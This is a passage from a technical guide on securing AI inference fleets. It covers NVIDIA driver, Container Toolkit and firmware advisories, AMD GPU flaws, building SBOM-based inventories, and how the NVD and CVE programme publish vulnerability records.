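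September's bulletin covers about eight times as many flaws as May's. Neither Security NEXT nor HardverFokusz.hu gives a reason for the increase. NVIDIA publishes a list of outside researchers and the flaws they reported, but the list shows only who found some of the flaws.

CVE-2026-47574, the flaw with the 9.9 score, does not affect the example company, which rents out containers and does not use vGPU software. Neither do the other 15 vGPU flaws or any driver flaw that exists only on Windows. The company still has to install the September update because the ordinary display driver has many high-severity flaws. A cloud provider that divides its cards among customers' virtual machines would treat CVE-2026-47574 as the most urgent of the 114 flaws. In CVSS 3.1 a local flaw cannot score above 9.3, so if the 9.9 is a CVSS 3.1 score, NVIDIA considered this flaw open to attack over a network.

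### How to read a driver bulletin

A bulletin contains a table of flaws and one or more tables of affected and fixed versions. The flaw table gives each CVE identifier, a description of the cause, a score and the possible effects. The description is worth reading before the score because it often names the component and operating system, which determine whether the flaw affects a host.

The version tables group cards into product lines. The RTX A6000 belongs under "NVIDIA RTX, Quadro, NVS", and data-centre cards appear under "Tesla", a name NVIDIA no longer uses for its new cards. Within each line, every driver branch has its own fix. CIRCL lists these first safe Linux versions for the May flaws, for the RTX cards:

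| Branch | First fixed version in May |
|---|---|
| R595 | 595.71.05 |
| R580 | 580.159.03 |
| R535 | 535.309.01 |

In May, a host on R535 could take its fix without changing branch, even though the fixed version's number was far lower than the others. NVIDIA's three years of support for R535 ended in June 2026, so such a host now has to move to a newer branch. CVE records do not all mark affected versions the same way. For RTX cards, they list every version *before* 595.71.05 as affected, so 595.71.05 itself is safe. For the vGPU guest driver, the record for CVE-2026-24195 lists every version up to *and including* 595.58.03, so 595.58.03 is itself vulnerable. A later section covers other problems with comparing installed versions with fixed ones.

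GamingOnLinux's *NVIDIA reveal more GPU driver security flaws for May 2026* (2026) reports NVIDIA's explanation that the R570 driver branch has reached end of life and is not included in the fixes. Its absence from the fixes does not mean R570 is safe. Operators still using it have to move to another branch, which usually needs more testing than an update within a branch, so it is best to switch before a branch loses support.

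NVIDIA has stopped regular driver development for three older chip generations, Maxwell, Pascal and Volta, but still issues security-only drivers for them. TweakTown's *NVIDIA releases new security driver for GTX 750 through GTX 10-series GPUs* (2026) says that NVIDIA plans these updates through 2028. The reports mostly concern gaming cards, but IT之家's *英伟达为 GTX 700-10 系显卡发布 582.78 安全更新，修复 114 个漏洞* says that the September release, 582.78 for Windows, also covers the Tesla V100, a data-centre card that some AI operators still own. R580 is the last branch to support these generations, so a Linux server with V100 cards needs the R580 fix, not 615.71.09, which HardverFokusz.hu names as a Linux version in its article about the old cards.

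GamingOnLinux noticed wrong driver versions in NVIDIA's May bulletin and contacted the company, which supplied the correct ones. ASCII.jp's copy of the table probably preserves some of the errors. It gives 580.126.09 as the fixed R580 version for GeForce cards on Linux, although the fix for RTX cards is the later 580.159.03. It also lists a fixed version for R570, but the number belongs to R535. Anyone who copied the original table into an update plan could have installed a driver that still had the flaws. It is worth checking a bulletin again after a few days, especially if its version numbers look inconsistent.

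Fixed drivers often come out before the security bulletin. TweakTown's *NVIDIA issues Security Bulletin for GeForce users* dates the fixed Windows driver, 596.36, to 28 April, three weeks before the May bulletin. UbuntuHandbook's *NVIDIA 615.71.09 Released with Better Windows Gaming on Linux* (2026) dates that driver to 9 September, three weeks before the September bulletin, and presents it as an update with new gaming features. An operator who installs only updates labeled as security fixes stays exposed during those weeks, when attackers can look for the flaws by comparing the public source code of the old and new kernel modules.

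Other sources can lag behind NVIDIA's bulletins. ASCII.jp dates the May bulletin to 18 May, but CIRCL's record for CVE-2026-24195 appeared only on 26 May, so people who watched only the CVE list learned of the flaw about a week late. Operators who get their driver from a Linux distributor may also wait. SUSE's *Security update for nvidia-modprobe.cuda, nvidia-open-driver-G06-signed, nvidia-persistenced.cuda* (2026) moved its driver packages to 580.126.09 on 11 February, two weeks after the January bulletin.

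### The Container Toolkit and other container tools

The Container Toolkit is a separate package from the driver, so updating the driver does not fix the toolkit's flaws. The most serious ones involve its hook, which processes a customer's image as root whenever a container starts on a rented host.

NVIDIA fixed the first of three serious flaws, CVE-2024-0132, in version 1.16.2 of its Container Toolkit in September 2024, after a report from Wiz. The toolkit checked a file path before using it, and a specially prepared container image could change where the path led between the two steps. The container could then reach the host's files, and an attacker could use that access to take control of the host. The flaw affected the default configuration and had a CVSS severity score of 9.0 out of 10.

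The fix for CVE-2024-0132 in version 1.16.2 was incomplete. For about five months, hosts running that version appeared to be patched, although a malicious image could still reach their files. In February 2025, NVIDIA published the remaining flaw as CVE-2025-23359, with almost the same description, and fixed it in version 1.17.4. Because the flaw had a new identifier, operators who had marked CVE-2024-0132 as fixed had to notice the new advisory to learn that their hosts were still vulnerable.

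CVE-2025-23266 followed in July 2025 and also scored 9.0, but it had a different cause. The hook inherited the container's environment variables, which are settings that a program reads when it starts. Some of these settings can make the program load additional code, so a malicious image could use them to run its own code on the host as root. Version 1.17.8 fixes the flaw, and NVIDIA also explained how to turn off the hook on hosts that could not be updated immediately.

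The example company should therefore have at least version 1.17.8 of the toolkit on its rented hosts. The chat hosts are less urgent because the company builds their images itself. Updating the toolkit does not replace the driver, so customers' running containers can normally continue, and the company has little reason to wait for the next driver update.

The company could also put each customer in a separate virtual machine, so that customers no longer share a kernel. This boundary is stronger, but it can also fail. TecAdmin's *CVE-2026-99312 KVM Escape & NoisyTCP CVE-2026-99288* describes a flaw in KVM, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines. Someone with root inside a virtual machine could read and write the host's memory, and researchers read about 127 GB of it on a host at DigitalOcean, a cloud provider. The flaw affects only servers with AMD processors, and only if the host lets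 virtual machines run their own virtual machines. Turning that feature off prevents the attack. Like the second toolkit flaw, this one came from an incomplete fix, made in 2022. Corrected stable kernels came out on 17 November 2026, but a week later Ubuntu was still preparing its version.

Some flaws in the tools around a GPU can be exploited without local access. DCGM Exporter is an NVIDIA program that reads temperatures, memory use and errors from GPUs and publishes them over the network for a monitoring system. Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (2026) reports that researchers at the company Lava found more than 2,000 servers where anyone on the internet could read these figures without a login. About a quarter also offered debugging functions, and many simultaneous requests to these could exhaust the exporter's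 memory and crash it. NVIDIA published this flaw, CVE-2026-47483, which has a score of 8.2, on 28 July.

The researchers first blamed operators for leaving the debugging functions open, but then got the same result with NVIDIA's unmodified container. A crash leaves the operator without information about the GPUs, and the extra load can slow the models on the same host if the exporter has no strict memory limit. The example company should let only its monitoring system reach the exporter and should check the rented hosts separately. At the GPU cloud provider Voltage Park, customers had set up all the exposed exporters.

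### A flaw in the management controller

CVE-2024-54085 is the management-controller flaw in AMI's MegaRAC firmware mentioned in section one. The security company Eclypsium found it, and AMI published a fix in March 2025. The firmware offers Redfish, a standard interface for managing servers over a network. An attacker could bypass Redfish's login because the controller relied on information in the request itself to determine where the request came from. The attacker could then take full control of the server, and could replace its firmware or keep it restarting endlessly.

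CISA added the flaw to the KEV catalogue on 25 June 2025, about three months after the fix. Installing this fix takes an extra step compared with a driver update, because AMI sends the corrected firmware to server makers, and each must adapt it to its own models before operators can install it. An inventory that lists servers only by maker and model may not show that they contain AMI's firmware.

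The usual interim protection is a separate management network that neither customers nor the internet can reach. This stops remote attackers but not necessarily an attacker on the server itself, because the host can also reach its controller over an internal Redfish connection. A customer who used a driver or toolkit flaw to become root on a rented host could therefore try to attack the controller next. If the example company finds that a customer has broken out of a container, it should check or reinstall both the operating system and the controller's firmware before renting the host to anyone else.

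### AMD GPUs and cloud providers' own chips

AMD also publishes security bulletins for its GPUs, but the routine for NVIDIA GPUs doesn't fully apply to them. The Linux kernel includes AMD's GPU driver, amdgpu, which AMD also packages separately. Operators who use the kernel's copy get fixes through their distributor's kernel updates. Since February 2024, the kernel project has assigned its own CVE identifiers, usually without a severity score. Operators of AMD GPUs therefore need to follow the kernel's announcements for the driver and AMD's bulletins for firmware and for ROCm, AMD's counterpart to CUDA.

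In January 2024, the security company Trail of Bits published LeftoverLocals (CVE-2023-4969), a flaw affecting some AMD GPUs. These GPUs did not clear a small, fast kind of working memory between programs, so one program could read what another had left there. The researchers used the flaw to reconstruct answers from another user's language model on the same GPU. AMD's fix was a new driver mode that clears this memory and stops programs from running on the GPU at the same time. The mode was off by default, so an operator who installed the new driver without reading AMD's bulletin could still be exposed.

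Google, Amazon and Microsoft design their own AI chips, which customers mostly use through the companies' cloud services. Customers still have to maintain some of the software. Someone who rents a virtual machine with Amazon's Trainium chips, for example, installs the Neuron driver and libraries in it and has to update them like any other package. The provider is responsible for the firmware and the software beneath the virtual machines, and customers usually can't see which versions are running.

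Microsoft and Google both promised in 2024 to publish CVE identifiers for critical flaws in their cloud services, even when customers have nothing to install. Less severe flaws may go unpublished, so a short list of public flaws for a custom chip is weak evidence that the chip is safer than an NVIDIA GPU. Before placing sensitive work on such a chip, a company can ask the provider whether different customers ever share one and how it would tell them about a firmware flaw.

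## Building an inventory of what is running

An advisory names a product and a range of versions, and the operator must then check whether any of its machines run them. Purchase records are rarely enough for this, because they leave out nested parts such as the Starlette inside SGLang or AMI's firmware inside another maker's server. The example company therefore needs an inventory, a regularly updated record of the software, settings and firmware on every host.

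In *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) examined 48 open-source projects for building and running AI systems and found that they pull in 11,508 packages, most of them indirectly. A company that only serves models uses fewer of these projects. The count includes only what package managers record, so it leaves out the GPU driver.

### The four inputs

| Input | What it covers | Tool or interface |
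|---|---|---|
| SBOMs | Packages and versions in each container image | A generator such as Syft, Trivy or cdxgen |
| Process scans | Programs and images that are running, and their open ports | Kubernetes or the container runtime; osquery on the host |
| Host facts | Kernel, GPU driver, Container Toolkit, GPU model, error correction | `uname`, `nvidia-smi`, `nvidia-ctk` |
| Firmware versions | GPU, management controller, BIOS | `nvidia-smi` for the GPU, Redfish for the rest |

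A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. The company generates one whenever it builds a container image and files it under the image's digest, a hash of the image's contents. Kubernetes, which starts and supervises containers across many hosts, reports the image digest of each running container, so the company can look up the matching SBOM.

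Filing SBOMs under a tag such as "latest" doesn't work, because the publisher can move the tag to a new image at any time. Two hosts that downloaded "latest" a week apart may run different versions of SGLang, and the SBOM describes at most one of them. Configuration files should also name images by digest, so that a restart cannot bring in a different version.

Process scans find programs that have no container image. osquery, an open-source tool, presents a host's processes, open ports and containers as database tables, so one query can cover the whole fleet. It can also list the library files that each process has loaded. A scan shows only what is running at that moment, so it misses programs that start and finish between scans.

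`nvidia-smi`, the command-line tool that comes with NVIDIA's driver, reports the GPU model, the error-correction setting and the version of the driver that the kernel has loaded. The Linux package manager reports the driver version on disk. The two can differ after an update until someone restarts the host. Until then, the host still runs the old driver although its package list looks correct. The running kernel can also differ from the installed one, and `uname -r` shows the running version.

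The error correction setting also has two values, because a change takes effect only after a restart or GPU reset. `nvidia-smi` calls them "current" and "pending", and the inventory should use the current one. The tool doesn't report the type of memory, which affects how vulnerable a card is to Rowhammer. The company can look up the memory type once for each GPU model.

`nvidia-smi` also reports the firmware version of the GPU System Processor. The management controller's version comes from Redfish, the interface that contained CVE-2024-54085, which lists the server's firmware. Many older servers support only IPMI, an earlier standard that also reports the controller's version. The company should send these queries from a machine on the management network, using a read-only account, because storing the controller's password on every host would expose it to an attacker who took over any one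 of them.

### What an SBOM contains

SBOMs come in two main formats. According to *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025), the Linux Foundation develops SPDX, an ISO standard, and the security non-profit OWASP introduced CycloneDX, which the standards body Ecma has adopted. Both hold much the same information, usually as a JSON file. An SBOM begins with details about itself, such as when it was made and with which tool, and then lists the components.

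Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap*, print part of a CycloneDX file for deepface, a face-recognition project. One of its entries has these fields:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Name | facenet-pytorch |
| Version | 2.5.3 |
| Licence | MIT |
| Package URL | pkg:pypi/facenet-pytorch@2.5.3 |

The package URL combines the package's source (here PyPI, the public Python package index), name and version. Scanners use it to look up flaws in the package.

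The choice of format can change the content. Wang and colleagues found that the three tools in their study that write both formats each gave different results for the same project depending on the format. One reason is that a tool may collect data from different places for each format. The company should choose one format and keep to it.

In July 2026, CISA and partner agencies published *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which replaces a US list from 2021. According to ASD's ACSC (2026), the Australian partner agency, the new list adds ten elements, including a hash and a licence for each component, the name and version of the tool that generated the SBOM, and the stage at which it did so.

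The three SBOM generators that Prado, Boinot and colleagues (2026) tested in *Mind the Gap* did not yet meet the draft. Syft and Trivy left the hash and the stage empty, and none of the three named a component's supplier, which the 2021 list already required. The hash is more useful to an operator than the stage, because it can show whether a file is the one the SBOM describes.

### Listing models and datasets

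A normal SBOM has no entry for model weights, though they are as much a part of a chat service as SGLang. Guidance from the G7 (2026), negotiated by the Italian and German cybersecurity agencies, proposes an "SBOM for AI" that also covers models and datasets. According to SecurityWeek, the entry for a model should include its name, identifier, version, producer, licence and hash, among other things. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, expects the guidance to change as AI develops (*Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026).

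The CycloneDX format can describe a model as a component, and the SPDX 3.0 format has fields for AI systems, though *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes adoption as limited. OWASP has a generator that takes the name of a model on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, and fills in the model's inventory entry. According to *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026), the generator reads the model's public repository, including the model card, a description by the model's publisher. The entry therefore depends on what the publisher chose to write.

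The example company can fill in the field it needs most, the model hash, because it keeps approved copies of its models in its own storage. It can calculate hashes from those copies and compare them with the hashes of the files on each host. A matching hash shows that nobody has swapped the file but, as Cesarano and Monperrus point out, it can't show how the model was trained. Dataset entries would help the company less, since it doesn't train its own models.

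### The record for one host

This is the example company's record for one chat host, made on the morning of 4 December 2026. "Declared" is what the configuration files specify, and "observed" is what the collectors found. The values are illustrative.

| Field | Declared | Observed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host and owner | chat-017, inference team | Reported at 02:10 UTC | Collector on the host |
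| Kernel | 6.8.0-124 | 6.8.0-124 | `uname` |
| GPUs | 8 × NVIDIA H100, HBM3 memory | 8 × NVIDIA H100 | `nvidia-smi` |
| Error correction | On | On for all eight | `nvidia-smi` |
| GPU driver | 580.159.03 | 580.159.03, installed and loaded | Package manager, `nvidia-smi` |
| GPU System Processor firmware | 580.159.03 | 580.159.03 | `nvidia-smi` |
| Container Toolkit | 1.17.8 | 1.17.8 | `nvidia-ctk` |
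| Management controller | 13.06.12, based on AMI MegaRAC | 13.06.12 | Redfish |
| BIOS | F14 | F14 | Redfish |
| SGLang image | Digest 4be1… | **Digest 9c07…** | Kubernetes |
| Starlette in that image | 1.0.1 | **0.52.1** | SBOM for each digest |
| Model weights | Hash d21a… | Hash d21a… | Collector on the host |
| Open ports | 30000 (SGLang), 9400 (DCGM Exporter) | 30000, 9400, **11434** | osquery |

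The host is running an older SGLang image than it should, with a vulnerable version of Starlette, and something is listening on an undeclared port. The driver matches its declared version, but that doesn't make it safe. The declared version, 580.159.03, has the May fixes but predates September's bulletin, so it is out of date.

A record for one of the 50 rented hosts would contain less. The company can read everything from the kernel downwards, and it should check error correction first because those hosts have RTX A6000 cards. The container images belong to the customers, so the company can record that a container is running, but it has no SBOM for it and normally no right to look inside.

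### How accurate SBOM generators are

The newest test on Python is by Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compliance*. They took 200 popular Python projects from GitHub, installed each project's dependencies in an empty environment and had pip, Python's package installer, list the result. They then compared this list with the SBOMs that four tools made from the source code. The averages were:

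| Tool | Installed packages that the SBOM listed | Listed packages that were really installed | Correct version, among packages found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft SBOM Tool | 66.4% | 44.4% | 69.8% |
| GitHub | 57.3% | 33.7% | 21.6% |
| Syft | 34.1% | 13.2% | 31.0% |
| Trivy | 32.3% | 20.3% | 27.4% |

The best tool still missed a third of the packages. Much of the trouble starts in the projects themselves, because Python lets developers name a package without specifying a version. Bhuiyan and colleagues looked at 9,575 libraries that had no version in GitHub's SBOMs, and in 62% of cases the project's requirements file gave none either. Syft and Trivy don't fill in missing versions. *Poking Around in the Dark* (Reichmann, Krane and colleagues, 2026) tested both tools on small Python programs, and they handled only the one that specified an exact version.

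A lock file removes this uncertainty because it records the exact version of every package the installer chose. *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (2025) gave Syft and Trivy the lock files of 65 Python projects, and both listed all 1,997 dependencies with the right versions. The test used the same lock files to check the results, so it shows only that the tools can read them. When Prado and colleagues removed the lock files from JavaScript and Rust projects, Syft and Trivy returned an empty SBOM, which an operator could easily mistake for a sign that the software has no dependencies.

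All these tests used source code. The example company scans finished images, where pip has already installed a specific version of each package and recorded its details, so the Python figures probably understate the quality of its SBOMs. Fewer tests have used images. *SBOMproof* (2025) found that Trivy and the tools from Google and Anchore, which makes Syft, detected exactly as many packages as the test images contained. The published examples are Debian and Alpine images, whose packages mostly come from the Linux distribution, so they don't show whether the tools do as well with Python packages. The company can check its own images by running `pip list` inside each one and comparing the output with the SBOM.

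The inventory also has to count the scans that fail. *Vulnerabilities, Secrets and Misconfiguration in the Highest-Exposure Docker Hub Images* (2026) ran six scanners on tens of thousands of public images. Trivy finished without an error on only 79.9% of them, while each of the other five did so on at least 94.6%. In most of the failures, several copies of Trivy running at once were waiting for the same cache. A build system that ignored the errors would have had no Trivy result for about one image in five. It is safer to stop the build when the scan fails or returns an empty list.

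### Components that SBOMs leave out

Some Python packages include compiled libraries. For example, a developer whose package needs OpenSSL can copy the library into it so that the package works across Linux systems. The auditwheel tool does this automatically. The host's package manager doesn't track the copy, and updating OpenSSL on the host doesn't change it.

Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues looked for such copies in the 100,000 most popular Python packages (*Cross-Ecosystem Vulnerability Analysis for Python Applications*, 2026). Only 1,878 contained them, but 28% of all PyPI packages depend on one of these, directly or indirectly. Of the 53 packages that bundled a decoding library from FFmpeg, 17 had a copy vulnerable to CVE-2025-9951, the video flaw behind vLLM's CVE-2026-22778.

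Since September 2025, auditwheel has been able to add an SBOM to the packages it builds. The SBOM lists only libraries copied from a Linux distribution, and about half of the 1,878 packages don't use auditwheel. A library's version number also may not show whether a vulnerability has been fixed, since distributions often fix an old version without changing the number. Alexopoulos and colleagues therefore compare the library's machine code with a database of libraries from past distribution packages. If there is no match, their tool gets the version from the library itself.

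On 217 test libraries, the tool found 99.5% of the known flaws with no false alarms, whereas at most a third of the flaws that four other tools reported were real. The comparison is biased toward the new tool, because the correct answers for 188 of the 217 libraries came from its own matching method. In a separate check by hand, however, it identified all 97 libraries correctly. The example company can start without this precision. The process scan already lists loaded library files such as `libxml2-3998bec4.so.2.9.1`, which shows that the library is there and roughly how old it is.

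Copied source code is harder to find. Reichmann and colleagues copied a file from a test package into programs in six languages, and none of five generators detected it in any of them. Prado and colleagues describe a partial remedy in cdxgen, which identifies possible copied JavaScript libraries from file names that contain a version and marks these matches with its lowest confidence level. This doesn't work when a developer pastes a single function, because there is no such file name to match. Until there is something better, the company can ask its own developers to note the origin of copied code, and rely on other projects' advisories for the rest.

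A declared version can also be wrong. *Software Dark Matter* (2026) found 648 copies of known vulnerable Java libraries in plugins for Jenkins, a widely used build server. SBOM-based scanners would miss or misjudge 54.6% of them because the plugin either didn't declare the library or declared a safe version but contained a vulnerable one.

### Software that nobody meant to run

A company can run a gateway it never chose, like the Red Hat customers who received LiteLLM as part of OpenShift AI. Check Point Research advises looking for copies of LiteLLM inside other platforms and internal tools, according to TechRadar's *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway*. The example company can do this by generating SBOMs for its own images and the ones it purchased, then searching them all for LiteLLM. It can also check its network logs. If a host other than the gateway connects to a model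 provider's API, some program on that host is using a model and probably storing a key for it.

Engineers also start their own servers, often just to try something out. They commonly choose Ollama because it is easy to install. According to The Hacker News, engineers often connect it to coding tools such as Claude Code, so the tools' output passes through the server's memory. A forgotten test server may therefore hold more confidential material than its owner realises.

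Port 11434 in the sample record is Ollama's default. A scan from another machine finds such a server only if it accepts outside connections, so the company also needs the list of open ports from the host itself. `nvidia-smi` helps too, because it lists the programs using each GPU. On a chat host, any listed program other than SGLang needs an explanation. These checks won't find servers on laptops or in a private cloud account. The company would probably find more of them if staff could easily register test servers without fear of an immediate shutdown.

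Customers can run what they like on the rented hosts, but the company can still scan its public addresses and warn a customer whose Ollama or monitoring server is open to the internet.

Renters have the opposite problem, since they know their own software but can't see everything underneath it. From inside a container, they can usually run `nvidia-smi` and read the GPU model, driver version and error-correction setting. The management controller is on a network they can't reach, so they can't read its firmware version. Their inventory should mark that field "unknown" and give the date they last asked the provider, because an empty field looks as though nobody needs to check it. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* (2026) extends the new SBOM elements to software as a service. That gives customers of a hosted model API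 some support when they ask for an SBOM, although the guidance doesn't oblige the provider to supply one.

### Comparing declared and observed state

The inventory goes out of date as soon as somebody changes a host, so the company should collect the observed values at least once a day, compare them automatically with the declared ones, and assign each difference to an owner. For chat-017, the inference team would find that the host was off during the last image update and came back with the old image, which the team can replace within minutes. The open port would take longer to resolve, because somebody has to find out who started the server and whether it held any customer data.

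Sometimes it is the declaration that needs correcting. An engineer may have changed a setting during an outage for a good reason and forgotten to record the change. If the automatic system restored the declared value, it could bring the outage back.

Updates to the SBOM generator cause false alarms, because hundreds of packages may seem to appear or vanish although nobody has changed an image. Wang and colleagues ran six tools in October 2024 and their newer versions a year later. For Python projects, a tool's new results agreed with its old ones on only 47% of packages, on average. The company should record the generator's version with each SBOM and, when it changes, rescan all current images before comparing results.

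Coverage, the share of hosts with a complete and recent record, is one of two figures that show whether the inventory works. The total number of hosts must come from a source other than the collectors, such as purchase records or the list of controllers on the management network. Otherwise, hosts that the collectors have never seen would be left out of the total, and coverage would look higher than it is. The company should also calculate coverage separately for each input, because firmware versions may be missing for 40 hosts even though every host reports its driver.

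The second figure is the age of the records. The number of hosts whose record is more than a day old is a better measure than the average age, which can hide hosts that have stopped reporting. If 190 of 200 hosts reported an hour ago and the other ten have been silent for 30 days, the average age is only about 37 hours, even though nobody knows what those ten hosts have been running for the past month.

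Neither figure can show that a complete-looking record is correct, so the company should test the inventory now and then. Somebody can start a harmless undeclared server on a test host and measure how long it takes to appear as a difference. The team can also time how long it takes to list every host that runs a Starlette version older than 1.0.1.

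## Where flaws are announced, and what each source leaves out

Once the example company has an inventory, it can look up which of its components have known flaws. The announcements reach it through several databases that copy from one another, and each copy takes time. The example here is CVE-2026-42208, a flaw in LiteLLM's key check that attackers tried to exploit in April 2026.

### One record, from the project to the scanner

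LiteLLM published its advisory in its own GitHub repository on Monday 20 April. A flaw also needs a CVE identifier from a numbering authority, an organisation that the CVE Program has authorised to assign them. NVIDIA is the authority for its own products. Most open-source projects are not authorities, but those on GitHub can ask GitHub for an identifier. *CVEs and the NVD Process*, a guide by the US standards institute NIST, explains that an authority can reserve an identifier while it is still working out the details.

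Assigning an identifier is the first step and can be the slowest. O'Flaherty (2026), in *CISA's CVE program shake-up*, reports that some flaws get an identifier almost at once and others only after weeks or months. The Ollama flaw that Cyera found waited eight weeks for one, from 2 March to 28 April.

Once the authority publishes the record, it appears in the CVE list with a description and references, and usually with a severity score. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST maintains, typically copies it within an hour. A NIST analyst may then "enrich" the record by reading the references, searching for other public information, choosing a weakness label and adding a CVSS score if there is none. The analyst also adds a CPE identifier, a standard product name that software can compare with an inventory. A colleague checks the result. NIST sets a deadline for this work only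 when a flaw enters CISA's KEV catalogue, and then allows one business day.

GitHub staff review advisories for common package registries, such as PyPI, and add the exact package name and version ranges. GitHub's automatic alerts depend on this review. CVE-2026-42208 reached the reviewed database four days after the project published its own advisory.

OSV, which Google runs, collects entries from GitHub, Python's own advisory database, several Linux distributions and other sources, and converts them to one format. Its main contribution is letting programs look up the known flaws in a package by name and version. One flaw can have several entries, each with its own identifier, and OSV links these identifiers as aliases.

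The operator's scanner gets the data last. Tools such as Trivy compare an image or its SBOM with a downloaded copy of these databases. If the example company's scanner fetches new data once a day and checks the images once a night, an entry that just misses both can wait almost two days. Sysdig recorded the first attempt to exploit CVE-2026-42208 only 36 hours after the GitHub entry. The company could shorten its part of the delay by sending the package lists from its stored SBOMs to OSV every hour, which doesn't require scanning the images again. This would not shorten the four days before the GitHub entry.

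### The NVD stops analysing everything

On 15 April 2026, five days before LiteLLM's advisory, NIST gave up its aim of analysing every vulnerability record. NIST (2026) explains that submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025. Its staff analysed nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still fell behind.

NIST now gives priority to flaws in the KEV catalogue, flaws in software that the US federal government uses, and flaws in "critical software" as defined under a 2021 executive order. Other new records still appear in the NVD, but with the label "Lowest Priority" and no date for analysis. NIST moved the unanalysed backlog from before 1 March 2026 into the category "Not Scheduled".

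NIST also no longer routinely adds its own severity score when the numbering authority has supplied one, and it reanalyses a changed record only if it knows that the change affects its earlier analysis. Anyone can request an exception by email, and NIST considers these requests as resources allow.

The volume has since grown much further. Abdullahi (2026) reported on 18 November, in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, that the year's count had passed 100,000. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, counts 109,348 records from January to 5 December in its dataset *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), compared with 47,801 in all of 2025. At its record pace of 2025, NIST could enrich about 38% of the 2026 total.

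In February, FIRST, an international association of security response teams, forecast about 50,000 vulnerability records for 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026). That was far too low, and FIRST later raised the figure to about 66,000, as Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) reports. Much of the growth probably comes from AI tools that search code for flaws. Epoch AI notes a large jump around 7 April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that trusted partners used to find flaws in their own software.

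Not every new record is a newly found flaw. Jerry Gamblin's *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (2026) names GitHub's backfill of advisories as one cause of the rise. Most records also concern products the example company doesn't own. But November's 17,223 records came to about 574 a day, too many for anyone to read, so the company has to filter them automatically.

### What the change means for inference frameworks

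Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* prints the categories of critical software. They include operating systems, container environments, web browsers, identity systems and network monitoring tools. Inference frameworks and LLM gateways are not among them. For the example fleet, the categories suggest roughly this treatment:

| Component | Closest category | Likely treatment in the NVD |
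|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | Operating systems | Priority |
| Container runtime and NVIDIA Container Toolkit | Container environments | Priority |
| GPU driver | None by name, though it runs in the operating system kernel | Uncertain |
| Management controller firmware | Possibly remote access tools | Uncertain |
| LiteLLM | None, though it manages keys as identity systems do | Probably lowest priority |
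| SGLang | None | Probably lowest priority |

NIST's general definition is broader than the categories and covers software with direct or privileged access to computing resources. Read literally, that could include SGLang. A framework also qualifies if a federal agency uses it, but the criteria don't list the products agencies use. An operator therefore can't count on a framework qualifying on either basis.

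The KEV route is dependable but applies only after attacks have begun. The authentication flaw in LiteLLM's tool support, CVE-2026-59822, entered the KEV catalogue eight weeks after it became public. If NIST had left it at the lowest priority until then, operators would have waited those eight weeks for an analysis of a flaw that attackers were already using.

A scanner that matches products only by the NVD's CPE identifiers can miss a flaw in SGLang even though a record of it exists. A scanner that uses GitHub's or OSV's data can still find the flaw, because those entries contain the Python package name. A company can test its scanner by scanning an image that contains an old LiteLLM version and checking whether all the known flaws appear.

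Filtering by severity can also miss flaws. In Epoch AI's data, 1,493 of November's records (8.7%) had no severity score, up from 3.7% in April. Some will probably get one later, but until then a rule that sends alerts only for scores of 7 or more would silently drop them. Records that do have a score are now less likely to have a second one to compare it with. Second scores were useful because they could differ. The two vLLM records for the same flaw had scores of 6.5 and 7.5, and only the higher one would trigger an alert under that rule.

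### Proposals to rebuild the NVD

On 12 August 2026, NIST asked the public how to modernise the database. *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* (Poireault, 2026) counts 30 questions in the request, with answers due by 13 October. NIST's *Shaping the NVD for the Future* adds that the institute is building V-etalon, an AI tool to help with enrichment, and revising the CPE standard to describe hardware better. That revision could help operators of GPUs and server firmware, which package databases don't cover.

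*The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI* proposes four structural changes to the whole CVE system, not only the NVD. Nick Leiserson, Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek wrote the response on behalf of the Institute for Security and Technology and the Software Safety Institute.

Douglas McKee of the security company Rapid7 described a more specific design, according to ITPro's *'The economics of vulnerability discovery have changed'*. Numbering authorities, vendors and researchers would supply the structured data themselves, and the NVD would combine it and make it consistent. CISA already does some of this through its Vulnrichment project, which adds missing details to CVE records, and has promised to let more organisations contribute.

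McKee's design would suit inference frameworks, because the people who fix vLLM or SGLang know best which versions are affected, but it would work only if they supplied the data. In *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026), Tom Alrich, who leads a working group on product identifiers, says that a large and growing share of new records have no machine-readable product identifier. His group promotes one such identifier, so he has an interest, but his claim is easy to check. CISA published a plan for better records in September. Caitlin Condon of the security company VulnCheck pointed out that many of the plan's suggested measures could be calculated today, but nobody publishes them.

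### Money for the CVE list, and the European database

All these databases depend on the CVE list for shared identifiers, and in April 2025 the list nearly lost its funding. The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE* puts the contract at $57.8 million. CISA extended the contract by 11 months on the day it ran out. Several members of the programme's board set up a CVE Foundation, which wants to move the list to a non-profit organisation with several funding sources.

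The CVE programme's funding is no longer in immediate danger. Brumfield (2026), in *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis*, reports that CISA and MITRE renegotiated the contract and that, according to unnamed sources, the programme now has a protected line in CISA's budget. Even the programme's board cannot see the contract, according to ChannelNews' *Le financement du programme CVE finalement pérennisé par la Cisa*. The protected budget line is also not a law, and DiMolfetta (2026), in *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program*, described a plan in June to write CISA's role into the 2027 defence bill.

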